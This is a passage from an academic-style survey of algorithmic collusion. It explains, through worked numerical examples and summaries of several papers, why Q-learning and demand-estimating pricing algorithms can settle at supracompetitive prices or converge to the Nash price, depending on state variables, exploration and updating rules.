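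A made-up rule shows why this ends a war. Suppose demand is steady at 300, the usual price is 125, and each firm produces 87.5 plus 0.3 for every point by which the last price fell short of 125. If the price drops to 115, each firm raises its output by 3, and the next price is 119. The shortfall shrinks from 10 to 6, then to 3.6 and 2.2, so the war fades over several periods. This works as long as each firm adds less than half a unit of output per point of shortfall. If each added more than half a unit, their combined response would push the price down further each time.

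When the experimenters forced one firm to expand, the other responded in this way. It responded more harshly when demand was low, because weak demand alone could not explain such a low price. With the larger shocks, the average rule was almost flat at high prices and only a large fall in price set off a price war, which is closer to Green and Porter's threshold.

The resemblance does not establish that the learners had found an equilibrium. The study reports how firms responded to an expansion, but not whether the expansion lost money, and it does not compute best responses. Price wars after weak demand are also not strictly necessary to sustain collusion in the market with two demand levels. Firms that could count periods might produce 75 each and return to 100 each for two periods after any price other than 140 or 160. A firm could then escape notice only by expanding to 95. It would gain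 1,100, but half the time it would be exposed and lose 1,250 in each of the next two periods, which is just enough to deter it at a discount factor of 0.95. Green and Porter's argument applies fully when shocks can take any value, so that no price is proof of cheating.

Calvano and colleagues also paired the trained learners with new partners and let them keep learning but not explore. The profit index fell from 0.75 to about 0.40, then rose back above 0.60 within a few thousand periods. In their 2020 market, where learners saw both prices, it had fallen to 0.20. Rules that depend only on the market price seem less closely fitted to one partner, although the two markets also differ in other ways.

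Algorithms can also earn high profits when there is too much noise for a collusive equilibrium to exist. Dou (2025) studied trading algorithms that learn to respond to large price movements much as Green and Porter's firms do. When random trading by others is heavy enough, fully rational traders have no collusive equilibrium of this type, but the algorithms still reached collusive outcomes. Dou attributes this to a self-confirming bias in what they learn.

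### Which states let learners reach the competitive outcome?

The same series of market prices can lead to different outcomes depending on how a program summarises it. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, proves this for actor-critic Q-learning. This learner stores its output rule separately from its Q-values. Each period it moves the rule a small step towards the output with the highest Q-value, with a random disturbance added. The steps shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. Possnig also assumes that the Q-values come to track the true value of each output against the rival's current rule, an assumption that plain Q-learning does not satisfy.

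Over time, each firm's rule drifts towards the best response to the other's. An equilibrium is stable if this drift brings the rules back after a small disturbance. The learners converge to any given stable equilibrium with positive probability and to an unstable one with probability zero. The theorem does not rule out endless cycles. If their rules do not depend on any state, the learners reach the one-shot Nash equilibrium of a standard output-setting market with probability one.

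Now let both firms observe a state that is either A or B. Write P_AB for the probability of moving from A to B, and P_BA for the reverse. Producing the one-shot Nash output in both states is always an equilibrium, and it is unstable if and only if

| b + r · δ · (P′_AB + P′_BA) / (1 − δ + δ(P_AB + P_BA)) | > 1.

Here b is the slope of a firm's one-shot best response to its rival's output, and it lies between −1 and 0 in these markets. A prime marks the change in a probability when one firm produces slightly more. r is the effect of the rival's output on a firm's profit, divided by the second derivative of that profit with respect to the firm's own output. All of these are evaluated at the one-shot Nash output.

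Suppose the state records whether last period's price was above or below a fixed cutoff. The chance of a low price does not depend on the current state, so P_AB and P_BA add up to one, and any change in output raises one by as much as it lowers the other. The second term is therefore zero and only b remains, so the one-shot equilibrium is stable and the learners can reach it.

Possnig compares this with a "direction-switching" state, in which a low price switches the state between A and B and a high price leaves it unchanged. Both switching probabilities equal P, the chance of a low price, and their changes add up instead of cancelling. In the linear market above, with average demand of 300, b is −0.5 and r is 50. If P is one half and the discount factor is 0.95, the one-shot equilibrium becomes unstable when an extra unit of output raises the chance of a low price by more than about 1.6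 percentage points. When the price is noisier, extra output changes that chance less, which makes the competitive outcome easier to learn.

The direction-switching state can also support a collusive equilibrium, with low output in A and high output in B. Possnig (2023), in an earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, explains the incentives. In A, a firm would like to expand, but this makes a low price more likely, and a low price starts the war. In B, a firm would like to cut back, but this makes a high price more likely, and a high price prolongs the war. For a class of price distributions, with suitable costs and enough patience, such an equilibrium exists. The learners can reach it if R_A and R_B are both at least zero and their sum is at most one, where

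R_s = [δ · P′_ss / (1 − δ + δ(P_AB + P_BA))] · (m_s / m′_s).

At the collusive outputs, P_ss is the probability of staying in state s, m_s is the price minus marginal cost in that state, and m′_s is the change in m_s when the firm produces slightly more. In a simulation from the 2023 version, learners that started near the one-shot equilibrium moved away from it and ended close to the collusive one.

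In those same markets, if the state is only last period's high or low price, the one-shot equilibrium is the only symmetric equilibrium. The 2021 simulations, in which learners that saw only the last price colluded, need not contradict this result. Those learners distinguished 37 prices rather than two, and a positive probability of reaching the competitive outcome does not rule out other outcomes. They also used plain Q-learning, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether their high profits were an equilibrium. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) extends the approach to firms that set prices, and again the outcome depends on the state variable together with market conditions.

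### Learners that punish themselves

A market price gives a firm some information about its rival. A firm's own last price gives none, yet *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) found high prices among Q-learners that saw only their own last price. The products were closer substitutes than in the standard market, and each firm chose from five prices. Over 100 simulations, prices and profits ended closer to the monopoly level than to the one-shot Nash level.

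Courthoud then forced one firm to undercut. The rival could not see the cut and kept its price high. The firm that had undercut then lowered its price further, which reduced its own profit, before returning to the high price. This self-punishment made the first cut look unprofitable.

An invented example shows how the learner reaches that conclusion. Suppose the rival always prices high and the discount factor is 0.95. The firm earns 10 from a high price, 14 from a moderate cut and 2 from a price that barely covers its costs.

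1. The firm normally prices high, and its Q-value for doing so is 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200.
2. In a random trial it makes the moderate cut and earns 14. Its state is now "moderate cut last period".
3. In this state the rock-bottom price has the highest Q-value, 2 + 0.95 × 200 = 192, because the firm expects to price high again afterwards.
4. The firm therefore updates its estimate for the moderate cut towards 14 + 0.95 × 192 = 196.4, which is less than 200.
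5. It charges the rock-bottom price, earns 2, and goes back to the high price.

The mistake is in step 3. After a cut, returning straight to the high price would be worth 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200, and cutting again would be worth even more. The learner has underestimated both, perhaps because it last tried them when its rival was pricing differently. To discover this, it would have to make two random choices in a row, first the cut and then one of these alternatives. Once the exploration rate has fallen to 1 percent, a learner with five prices and the usual exploration schedule can expect to make any particular pair of random choices only about 0.5 times in its remaining training, so the mistake will often survive.

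Since the rival never reacts, the firm in the example could earn 14 in every period. Courthoud confirmed that such gains exist by freezing one algorithm and restarting the other's exploration, which raised the retrained algorithm's earnings. Retraining brought no gain against a rival that always charged the one-shot Nash price.

Courthoud notes that self-punishment fits Harrington's definition of collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment, but leaves open whether it should count. Self-punishment does not make undercutting unprofitable, because it deters only a firm that responds badly to its own price cut. These high prices are better described as a rest point of the learning process than as tacit collusion.

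### Why own-price rules survive a change of partner

Eschenbaum and colleagues trained learners that saw only their own last price, then stopped the learning and paired them with partners from other training runs. Profits were almost the same as in training, whereas learners that saw both prices had reverted to one-shot Nash play. Restarting the original pairs from random prices also made little difference.

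This robustness follows largely from the restriction, because a frozen rule that depends only on the firm's own last price produces the same sequence of prices from a given start whoever the partner is. The informative findings are that the rules usually led to the same final prices from any start and that different training runs produced similar profits. A partner that keeps learning can exploit such a frozen rule, and the algorithms earned less than with frozen rules when Eschenbaum and colleagues let them keep updating after the change of partner.

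High profits also appeared in only some of the eight cost settings, mainly those with higher costs. Product quality rose with cost, so profits at the one-shot Nash and monopoly prices were the same in every setting. The settings differed in where those two prices lay among the 20 available. When costs were high, most of the available prices were below the Nash price. How far above the competitive level own-price learners end up therefore depends partly on which prices their designers let them try.

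### When each firm's signal is private

In the 2021 simulations and in Possnig's model, both firms see the same signal, so they can start and end a price war together. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (also listed as *Learned Collusion*), studies what happens when chance affects each firm's profit separately. The learners play a game like the two-price game and never stop exploring. They have no state, so their only record of the past is their Q-values.

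The two Q-learners can fall into long phases in which both have low Q-values and mostly set low prices. Shocks to profit make cooperation harder to sustain. To leave a low-price phase, both learners must try the high price at about the same time, which is especially hard when the shocks are private.

Compte then lets each firm add a fixed bonus to the Q-value of the cooperative action, with each firm choosing the size of its bonus in its own interest. Firms often choose a positive bonus because it makes low-price phases rarer and shorter. With these bonuses, cooperation is about equally high whether shocks are shared, private or absent. The outcome is an equilibrium only in a limited sense, because a firm can change its bonus but can't switch to a different algorithm.

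Learners that cannot see their rivals' prices can still store the memory that collusive strategies need in past market prices, their own last price or their Q-values. Once learning stops and the pricing rules are fixed, only the market price can support collusion as an equilibrium, because it is the only one of the three that still changes when a rival cheats.

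## What if they see nothing but their own profit?

Once learning stops, stateless learners cannot punish a price cut, so they cannot hold prices above the one-shot Nash level in equilibrium. In some simulations, they still end up at higher prices. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, found collusive behaviour among firms that choose outputs, and they describe Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain such behaviour where firms can neither punish nor communicate. But the stateless learners that Calvano and colleagues tried in 2020 came close to the competitive level, so the outcome must depend on details of the learning process.

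### How a high price unravels

In the two-price game, firms earn 10 each when both price high and 4 each when both price low, and a firm that undercuts earns 14 while its rival earns nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0, each firm's estimate for a price is a running average of the profits that price has earned, weighted toward recent ones. Both firms are now pricing high, and each has an estimate of 10 for the high price. Each also has an estimate of 4 for the low price, left over from a time when both priced low.

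A firm's estimate for the low price changes only when the firm charges it. Each lone trial earns 14 and closes a tenth of the distance between the estimate and 14, so after n trials the estimate is

14 − 10 · 0.9^n.

That is 5 after one trial, 9.70 after eight and 10.13 after nine. The firm must therefore try the low price nine times before it switches, even though a low price earns more against any rival price. If the firm picks its price at random in 1 percent of periods, and half of those picks are low, nine trials take 1,800 periods on average.

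Each trial also costs the rival a period's profit. The rival's estimate for the high price drops from 10 to 9 and, if exploration is rare, recovers before the next trial. After the ninth trial the estimate cannot recover, because the first firm now always charges the low price. If the rival has never tried the low price itself, its estimate for that price is still 4. It keeps charging the high price until nine periods without profit have reduced its estimate for that price to 3.87, and then it switches to the low price.

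Both firms now earn 4. The first firm's estimate for the low price, which had climbed to 12.3, falls below 10 within four periods, and the firm goes back to the high price. The rival doesn't follow, because its own low-price estimate never drops below 4. The first firm alternates between the two prices while both of its estimates fall. After nine periods of earning nothing from the high price, it abandons that price, and both firms price low from then on.

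### Why the high price comes back

The result is different if the rival has been exploring too. Suppose it had already tried the low price seven times, which puts its estimate for that price at 9.22:

| | First firm: high | First firm: low | Rival: high | Rival: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ninth trial | 10 | 9.70 | 10 | 9.22 |
| After the ninth trial | 10 | 10.13 | 9 | 9.22 |
| After one period with both prices low | 10 | 9.51 | 9 | 8.70 |

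After the ninth trial, both firms switch to the low price. They earn 4 each, and a single period of this pulls their estimates for the low price below those for the high price. The high-price estimates have not changed because neither firm charged that price. Both firms then return to the high price in the same period, and their estimates for it climb back towards 10. Neither firm saw what the other charged, although the pattern looks like a brief price war followed by forgiveness.

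Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this mechanism "spontaneous coupling". The firms explore independently, but their estimates move together because each firm's profit depends on both prices. The estimate for the high price stays high because it dates mostly from periods when both firms charged that price.

The study uses a game in which two players have two dollars each and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and is split equally. If both players invest, each receives 2g. If only one invests, that player receives g and the other receives 2 + g. If neither invests, both keep 2. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so this is another version of the two-price game, and a larger g makes cooperation more attractive. The learners explored in 10 percent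 of periods, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. They learned to keep their money when g was low, but invested most of the time when it was high, with short and irregular interruptions.

To explain this, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random process with a smooth one in which every estimate moves by its average change. With exploration rate ε, a learner updates its greedy action with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other action with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, it updates the greedy action 19 times as often. They prove that cooperation cannot last if

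ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − g)/g),

a threshold of about 0.18 for g = 1.2 and 0.67 for g = 1.8. Below the threshold, some starting estimates still lead to permanent defection. Others lead to a state in which the two estimates are equal and the players divide their time between the actions. At ε = 0.1, their formula implies that investing is the greedy action about 86 percent of the time for g = 1.2 and 99 percent for g = 1.8. The proof assumes that both learners start with identical estimates.

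### Updating the prices that nobody charged

Coupling depends on some estimates going out of date. A learner can prevent this by counterfactual updating, in which it revises the estimate for every price each period, using the profit that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the two-price game, a low price always earns 4 more than a high price against the same rival price, so the low-price estimate minus the high-price estimate moves towards 4. If this difference starts at −6, it is 4 − 10 · 0.9^n after n periods and turns positive after nine. The firm therefore needs nine ordinary periods with no exploration, instead of the nine random trials it needed before. The discount factor makes no difference, because the update adds the same future value to both estimates.

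John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared the two kinds of updating in simulated price competition. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) reports that, without exploration, learners that updated only their estimate for the price they charged could get stuck at any level where their prices matched. Learners that updated counterfactually converged to the Nash price. Xu and Zhao prove a stronger result for a class of pricing games described below, showing that counterfactual learners reach the Nash price from any starting estimates. Banchio and Mantegazza likewise show that algorithms updating all their estimates at the same speed avoid coupling.

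In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) object that the algorithms of Asker and colleagues explore mechanically, while earlier algorithms explored at random. They maintain that, with random exploration, learners that update only the estimated value of the price they charge learn genuinely collusive strategies. This can be true only of learners with some memory.

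Counterfactual updating also needs information that a firm in this position usually lacks. To calculate what another price would have earned, the firm must know, or infer from its profit, both the rival's price and how demand responds. Less information may be enough to reduce collusion, however. Conjeaud (2023) reports in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* that Asker and colleagues found much less collusion when the learners knew only that demand falls as price rises.

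In games with several equilibria, counterfactual updating does not necessarily make the outcome more competitive. Xu and Zhao cite a simulation in which it reduced competition among three unequal bidders in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

### Which prices survive if exploration never stops?

Most learners cannot update counterfactually, so exploration has to correct their estimates. Xu and Zhao ask whether it eventually does. In the games they cover, two firms choose from the same list of prices, and four conditions hold:

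- When the firms match prices, a higher price earns both of them more.
- The firm with the higher price receives the same minimum payoff, however far its rival undercuts it.
- At every matched price above the lowest, some undercut is profitable.
- A higher price from the rival never lowers a firm's profit.

The lowest price on the list is then the only Nash equilibrium. This class of games includes the two-price game, markets where firms sell identical products and the cheaper firm serves every customer, and auctions in which two bidders value the object equally. It excludes the standard test market, where the more expensive firm keeps some of its customers. Xu and Zhao extend the analysis to such markets in a companion paper.

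Without exploration, every run provably ends with both firms charging the same price forever, which can be any price on the list. Each firm's estimate for that price equals the profit from charging it permanently, and its estimates for all other prices are lower. Unequal prices cannot last because the undercut firm's estimate for its current price keeps falling until it switches to another.

Now let both firms explore at a small constant rate ε for ever. As ε approaches zero, the long-run share of time that the pair spends away from one particular state also approaches zero. In this "Nash state", both firms charge the lowest price, and the estimate for every price a is

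Q(a) = u(a, 1) + δ · u(1, 1)/(1 − δ),

where u(a, 1) is the profit from charging a against a rival at the lowest price, and u(1, 1) is the Nash profit. In the two-price game with a discount factor of 0, this means an estimate of 4 for the low price and 0 for the high price.

The proof compares how hard it is to enter and leave each resting state. When exploration is rare, the chance that both firms explore in the same period, which is of order ε², is far smaller than the chance that one does, which is of order ε. From every resting state with prices above the Nash level, one random move by one firm is enough to bring the pair closer to the Nash state. The nine trials in the two-price game are a chain of such moves, since the pair comes to rest after each one with a higher estimate for the low price.

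To leave the Nash state, both firms must try the high price together more than once. In the two-price game, a firm that tries the high price alone earns nothing, so its estimate of that price's value stays at zero. The estimate rises only when both firms try the high price in the same period, and it takes five such periods to pass 4. With an exploration rate of 1 percent, a given firm tries the high price about once in 200 periods, but both try it together only about once in 40,000.

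With more than two prices, the path is less direct. Firms undercut each other until the winning price earns less than the estimate for it, and then both jump back to higher prices. The same prices can recur many times, but Xu and Zhao argue that the estimates do not repeat with them. A firm abandons a price only after its estimate for that price has fallen, so each round of undercutting lowers the excessive estimates for low prices. Their proof therefore ranks states first by those estimates and then by the prices charged.

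How firms explore also matters here. Arthur Dolgopolov had studied the prisoner's dilemma, the general form of the two-price game, and found that only mutual defection survives in the long run under ε-greedy exploration, while cooperation can survive under logit exploration for some payoffs and learning rates. A logit learner tries an action less often the further the action's estimated value falls below the best one. As Xu and Zhao point out, this makes the learner very slow to retest a competitive price whose estimate has fallen far.

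### Why the long run can be out of reach

Exploration can also push learners away from the Nash state. Each update adds the discounted value of the best current estimate to the profit just earned. Suppose a firm earns 10 per period at its usual price and occasionally tries a price that earns only 2. Its estimate for that price moves towards 2 + δ · 10/(1 − δ), because the firm expects to go straight back to its usual price. If it charged the price for ever, it would receive only 2/(1 − δ):

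| Discount factor | Value of charging the poor price for ever | Estimate after many isolated trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 192 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the firm's estimate for the usual price is 200, only slightly above the 192 for the poor price. If the rival starts to undercut, the estimate for the usual price soon drops below 192 and the firm moves to the poor price. It earns 2 per period there, so the estimate for the poor price falls towards 40 and the firm moves to a higher price. If its rival is doing the same, the two may meet at a high price again. Undercutting has lowered the estimate for the poor price, but later random trials raise it again.

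Xu and Zhao approximate this back-and-forth by a random walk. The pair starts L steps from the Nash state. Each exploration moves it one step closer with probability p, one step back with probability q, and otherwise leaves it where it is. At the starting point it cannot move further back. The expected number of explorations until it arrives is

H = L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] · [(q/p)^L − 1],

or L(L + 1)/(2p) if p and q are equal. The balance between p and q has an enormous effect:

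| p | q | Explorations needed, L = 20 | Explorations needed, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 180 | 380 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 840 | 3,280 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | about 99,500 | about 330 million |

The time grows roughly in proportion to the walk's length when the walk tends towards the Nash state, but exponentially when it tends away.

A higher discount factor δ slows convergence in two ways. Xu and Zhao split the learning rate α into two parts. The first, α(1 − δ), governs how quickly the learner responds to the profits it earns, and reducing it lengthens the walk. The second, αδ, governs how strongly exploration inflates the estimates for poor prices, and increasing it tilts the walk away from the Nash state. With α = 0.15, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the first part from 0.075 to 0.0075 and raises the second from 0.075 to about 0.143. The time to convergence therefore grows faster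 than exponentially with the discount factor.

Xu and Zhao tested this on two firms that sold identical products and chose among 100 prices between 0.1 and 1. The exploration rate ε was one in ten billion, so they used accelerated simulations and measured time in units of 1/ε, the average wait for an exploration. They ran 100 sessions per setting. The runs they could complete reached the Nash price, but some settings took too long to simulate. They chose L, p and q, which are not directly observed, to fit the simulated times. The fitted model also predicted times for settings they had not used in the fit, which is better evidence for the model than the fit itself.

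The model implies that slower learning lengthens the walk but also weakens the inflation. At a discount factor of 0.75, lowering the learning rate first lengthened the time to convergence, then shortened it sharply, and then lengthened it again. So a firm or regulator cannot assume that slower learning always delays the competitive outcome.

Similar calculations help explain a difference between auction formats. In earlier simulations by Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, stateless Q-learners bid competitively in second-price auctions but not in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Xu and Zhao find that both formats lead to the same equilibrium, but at very different speeds. When bidders explored only best responses, with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, reaching the equilibrium took one exploration in the second-price format and more than 10,000 in the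 first-price format. At an exploration rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 explorations would take about ten million periods. Convergence was far slower still when bidders also explored higher bids.

### Two theories of rare exploration

In Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, rare exploration sustains cooperation. This seems to conflict with Xu and Zhao's theorem, in which cooperation disappears in the long run if exploration continues, no matter how rare it is.

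The two analyses take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let each update become very small while the exploration rate stays fixed. Random differences between the learners then average out, and two learners that start with identical estimates keep them identical. Xu and Zhao keep the updates at a fixed size and let exploration become rare. Each trial then changes one learner's estimates at a time, so the learners can drift apart. This matters in the two-price example, where the high price collapsed when one firm had made nine trials and its rival none, but returned after one period when the rival had made seven.

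Xu and Zhao tested the smooth theory in the investment game. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 made cooperation less common for values of g up to 1.6, although the theory predicts the opposite. With a learning rate of 0.005, play eventually reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where, on their normalised payoffs, exploiting a cooperating partner earns only 7 percent more than cooperating.

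These results favour Xu and Zhao's account when exploration is very rare. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory matched simulations well at the more common exploration rate of 0.1, and it describes the cycles that an observer would see for a long time.

### What if exploration stops?

In most pricing simulations, exploration eventually stops, so the long-run theorem does not apply to them. Once it stops, the two learners stay at whatever matched price they have reached.

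Xavier Lambin studied a simple version in which both firms first choose entirely at random and then stop exploring. Xu and Zhao report that he found convergence to supracompetitive outcomes. The two-price game shows how this can happen. Against a random rival, the high price earns 5 on average and the low price earns 9. With a discount factor of 0, those are roughly the firms' estimates when exploration ends. Both firms therefore choose the low price, but because their rival now does the same, each earns only 4. After 16 periods, the estimate for the low price has fallen below 5, and each firm switches to the high price. If their estimates are close enough for them to switch together, they earn 10 each and keep choosing the high price. Both firms explored thoroughly, but they did so while their rival was choosing at random, which it no longer does. According to Chica and colleagues, Lambin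 and Ibrahim Abada had already attributed seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration.

Chica and colleagues prove a related result for learners that do condition on last period's prices. Their firms explore for a limited time, choosing prices with higher estimates more often, and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate starts at zero, the firms lock in a supracompetitive price with positive probability. The proof considers one path where every firm charges the same high price throughout the exploration phase. No firm undercuts, so the estimate for undercutting stays at zero while the estimate for the high price rises.

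This path does not depend on the firms' memory, so stateless learners could lock in the same way. Lock-in could also happen at the competitive price, because the argument requires only that the price earn a positive profit. The theorem shows that lock-in is possible but gives little idea of how often it happens. The chance of following this one path shrinks with every extra period of exploration, because the firms could try something else in each period. As in the 2026 audit of learners that see each other's prices, firms keep a high price because they never try the deviation that would earn them more.

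### When only one firm explores

If one firm explores and the other does not, the high price should collapse, as it did in the two-price game when only one firm had tried undercutting. Conjeaud proves this for stateless learners in a broad class of games, including those with the standard form of demand, when the price grid runs from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

Suppose firm A never explores and firm B explores at a constant rate. Sooner or later, B charges the competitive price for many periods in a row. During that run, A's estimate for any higher price it charges falls, until its estimates for all higher prices are below the value of permanent competition and A moves to the competitive price. Since A never explores, it never tries the higher prices again, and their estimates stay low. B then faces a rival with a fixed price and learns the best response, which is also the competitive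 price.

B earns less than the Nash profit because it keeps trying random prices, and A earns more because some of those prices are high. If neither firm explores, their average profit over all starting estimates is above the Nash level because some starting estimates lock them into high prices.

Conjeaud uses these results to study firms that choose their exploration rates before learning starts. Never exploring is the best reply to a rival that never explores, and both firms earn more than the Nash profit in every equilibrium of this choice. Equilibrium here means only that neither firm would prefer a different exploration rate; their later prices need not be best responses. In simulations of the standard market with 15 prices, Conjeaud also found an equilibrium in which both firms explored more than would have maximised their joint profit. By exploring more, a firm can undercut more often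 while its rival is still pricing high.

Xu and Zhao's simulations suggest the same. Preventing just one firm from trying unprofitable prices was enough for the pair to reach the Nash price in a reasonable time. Xu and Zhao also describe Lambin's study of a market that a second firm enters after the incumbent has finished exploring. Only the newcomer still explored, and prices converged to the Nash level.

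### When firms change prices at different times

Coupling also requires both firms to return to the high price together. In their 2026 paper, Conjeaud and colleagues had two stateless learners each update their price at their own random times. Whenever one firm updated its price, the other updated at the same moment with probability q. They used the standard demand with 20 prices, a learning rate of 0.1 and constant exploration rates, and ran 100 simulations per setting. Profits rose above the competitive level when q was high and were close to it when the firms never updated together.

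In the table for the two-price game, both firms would switch back to the high price after one period of low prices. The mechanism fails if only the first firm can change its price then. That firm charges the high price alone and earns nothing until the rival moves, so its estimate for the high price falls. By the time the rival is ready to raise its price, the first firm may have cut its own again.

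Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by having two learners, each with two prices to choose from, move at the same time for 100,000 updates and then at different times. While they moved at the same time, the learners alternated between high and low prices and their estimates stayed high. After the switch, the estimates fell and both learners priced low most of the time.

The profit index is harder to interpret at high exploration rates. In these simulations, the index fell as exploration increased from a low level, then rose again because firms that pick prices at random often charge high ones. A high index at those rates is therefore not evidence of coupling.

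### A market where the learners do reach the Nash price

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a pricing game in which independent, stateless Q-learners that choose simultaneously reach the Nash price. Each firm sells 10 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, at a unit cost of 1, and chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 9. At the Nash price of 4, each firm earns a profit of 18. Over 20 runs of 50,000 periods, the average price in the last 5,000 periods was 4.00. In a similar game where firms chose outputs, average output was 2.95, compared with a symmetric Nash output of 3.

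The payoffs suggest one reason. Collusion adds little profit here, since two firms earn 20 each when both charge 5 and 18 each when both charge the Nash price of 4. Against a rival that picks at random, 4 is also the best choice, earning 19.5 on average, while 5 earns 18. A learner that considers only current profit would therefore start at 4 after a period of random exploration. Once its rival also charges 4, its estimate for that price falls to 18, which only equals its estimate for 5, and a firm that tries 5 alone earns just 16. In the two-price game, competing earned each firm a profit of 4, less than the 5 that the high price had earned against a random rival, so both firms had a reason to leave the competitive price at the same time.

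## Do other learners that ignore rivals end at high prices?

Firms have simpler ways than Q-learning to set prices from their own records. A firm can fit a demand curve to its past prices and sales and charge the price that maximises profit on that curve. It can also track the average profit from each price and favour the price with the highest average. Both methods ignore the rival, as if the firm were a monopolist. If they also produce high prices, Q-learning can't be the only cause.

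### How an unseen rival distorts a demand estimate

Suppose two firms have no costs and each sells

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

Each firm earns 2.44 per period at the one-shot Nash price of 2.5/1.6 = 1.56, and 2.60 at the price that maximizes joint profit, 2.5/1.2 = 2.08. Neither firm knows the demand formula or records its rival's price. Each fits a straight line to its own prices and sales, then charges the price that would maximize its profit if that line were correct, which is the intercept divided by twice the absolute value of the slope.

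If both firms charge 1 in one period and 2 in the next, each sells 1.9 and then 1.3. Sales fall by 0.6 when the price rises by 1, so each firm estimates a slope of −0.6. The true effect of a firm's own price is −1, but the rival's simultaneous increase offsets some of the lost sales. Statisticians call this error in the slope omitted-variable bias. The best price on the fitted line, 2.5 − 0.6p, is 2.08.

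The bias can also lower prices. Suppose one firm charges 1 while the other charges 1.5, and then they swap. Each sells 2.1 at the lower price and 1.4 at the higher one, so each estimates a slope of −1.4 and charges 1.25. If the two prices instead move independently, the estimated slope is −1, and the intercept absorbs the rival's average effect. Each firm then charges the best response to its rival's average price, and both end up at 1.56.

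| How the two prices moved | Estimated slope | Price both firms reach | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | −0.6 | 2.08 | 2.60 |
| Independently | −1 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| In opposite directions | −1.4 | 1.25 | 2.19 |

For cases between these, let r be the average change in the rival's price that accompanied an increase of 1 in the firm's own price. If both firms have the same r and settle on the same price, that price is 2.5/(1.6 − 0.4r). Each firm behaves as if its rival would match a fraction r of any price change.

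The high price is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and no threat of punishment supports it. When both firms charge 2.08, each firm's fitted line predicts that cutting its price to 1.67 would reduce its profit to 2.50. But if the rival stayed at 2.08, the cut would raise the firm's profit to 2.78. As with many of the Q-learners in earlier sections, each firm's beliefs fit everything it has observed but are wrong about a price cut it never tries.

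*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) analyses sellers of this kind. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate demand, prices can converge to the Nash price, the joint-profit price, or one of many other limits set by the initial conditions. In the example, if both firms know the true slope of −1 and estimate only the intercept, they can settle only at the Nash price of 1.56. If both know the intercept of 2.5 and estimate only the slope, they can settle only at the joint-profit price of 2.08, because firms that charge the same price p each sell 2.5 − 0.6p. If they must estimate both numbers, the outcome depends on how their prices happened to move together.

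### When firms explore only at the start

Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, point out that Cooper and colleagues obtained their many limits by constructing a short price history for each one. In the example, if both firms charge 1 and then both charge 2, they charge 2.08 from then on. Constructing histories this way shows which prices can last, but not which ones firms are likely to reach. Baek and colleagues therefore have firms start with a phase of independent random prices. Each firm then refits its demand line every period and charges the best price given that line, with no further exploration.

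The firms explore independently, but their prices become correlated afterwards. Suppose each firm in the example first tries 100 prices around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ignoring sampling error, both estimate a slope of −1 and raise their price to 1.45, the best response to the rival's average price of 1. This joint increase is far larger than the earlier random changes. In the next period, the estimated slope is about −0.82 and both firms charge about 1.66, which is above the Nash price. One period later, the slope is about −0.71 and the price is 1.83.

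Baek and colleagues prove that this joint movement sustains itself when the number of periods is large. While every firm prices above its own past average, those averages rise, which raises every firm's estimate of demand, so no firm can be the first to price below its average. The same argument applies in reverse when all firms price below their past averages.

How high prices go depends on where the firms explored. When both explore around the same price, with very little variation and a long period of learning afterwards, the theorem gives these limits for the example:

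- If they explore below 1.56, the price rises to 2.08.
- If they explore between 1.56 and 2.08, the price stays where they explored.
- If they explore above 2.08, the price falls to 2.08.

Firms that explore prices around 1.8 illustrate the middle case. Based on their first estimates, both start cutting their prices towards 1.61. But cutting together flattens the slopes they estimate, and prices stop falling once r reaches about 0.53.

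If the firms explore around different prices, the theorem applies only when both firms' average prices start above their best responses to each other's average, or both start below. For example, it covers starting averages of 1.7 and 1.8, because the best responses are near 1.6, but not 1.0 and 2.2, because one firm would raise its price while the other cut its own. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting averages always meet this condition.

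Baek and colleagues also simulated a rental market with data from Boston. They treated 801 representative homes as separate firms and set costs so that the observed rents were the Nash benchmark. For half of the homes, the rent that would maximise joint profit was 24 to 26 percent above that benchmark. The simulations used starting rents ranging from 20 percent below the observed rents to 30 percent above. For most of these starting rents, final rents were above the benchmark after 50 periods of exploration and 450 of estimation. When the firms explored for ten periods at about 20 percent below observed rents, nearly all rents were well above the benchmark within five more periods. By contrast, tabular Q-learners need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices.

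Rents stayed closest to the benchmark when firms explored around observed rents, which is where landlords would most naturally start. The simulation can't show whether actual rents in Boston are competitive, because it assumes they are.

### When firms keep exploring

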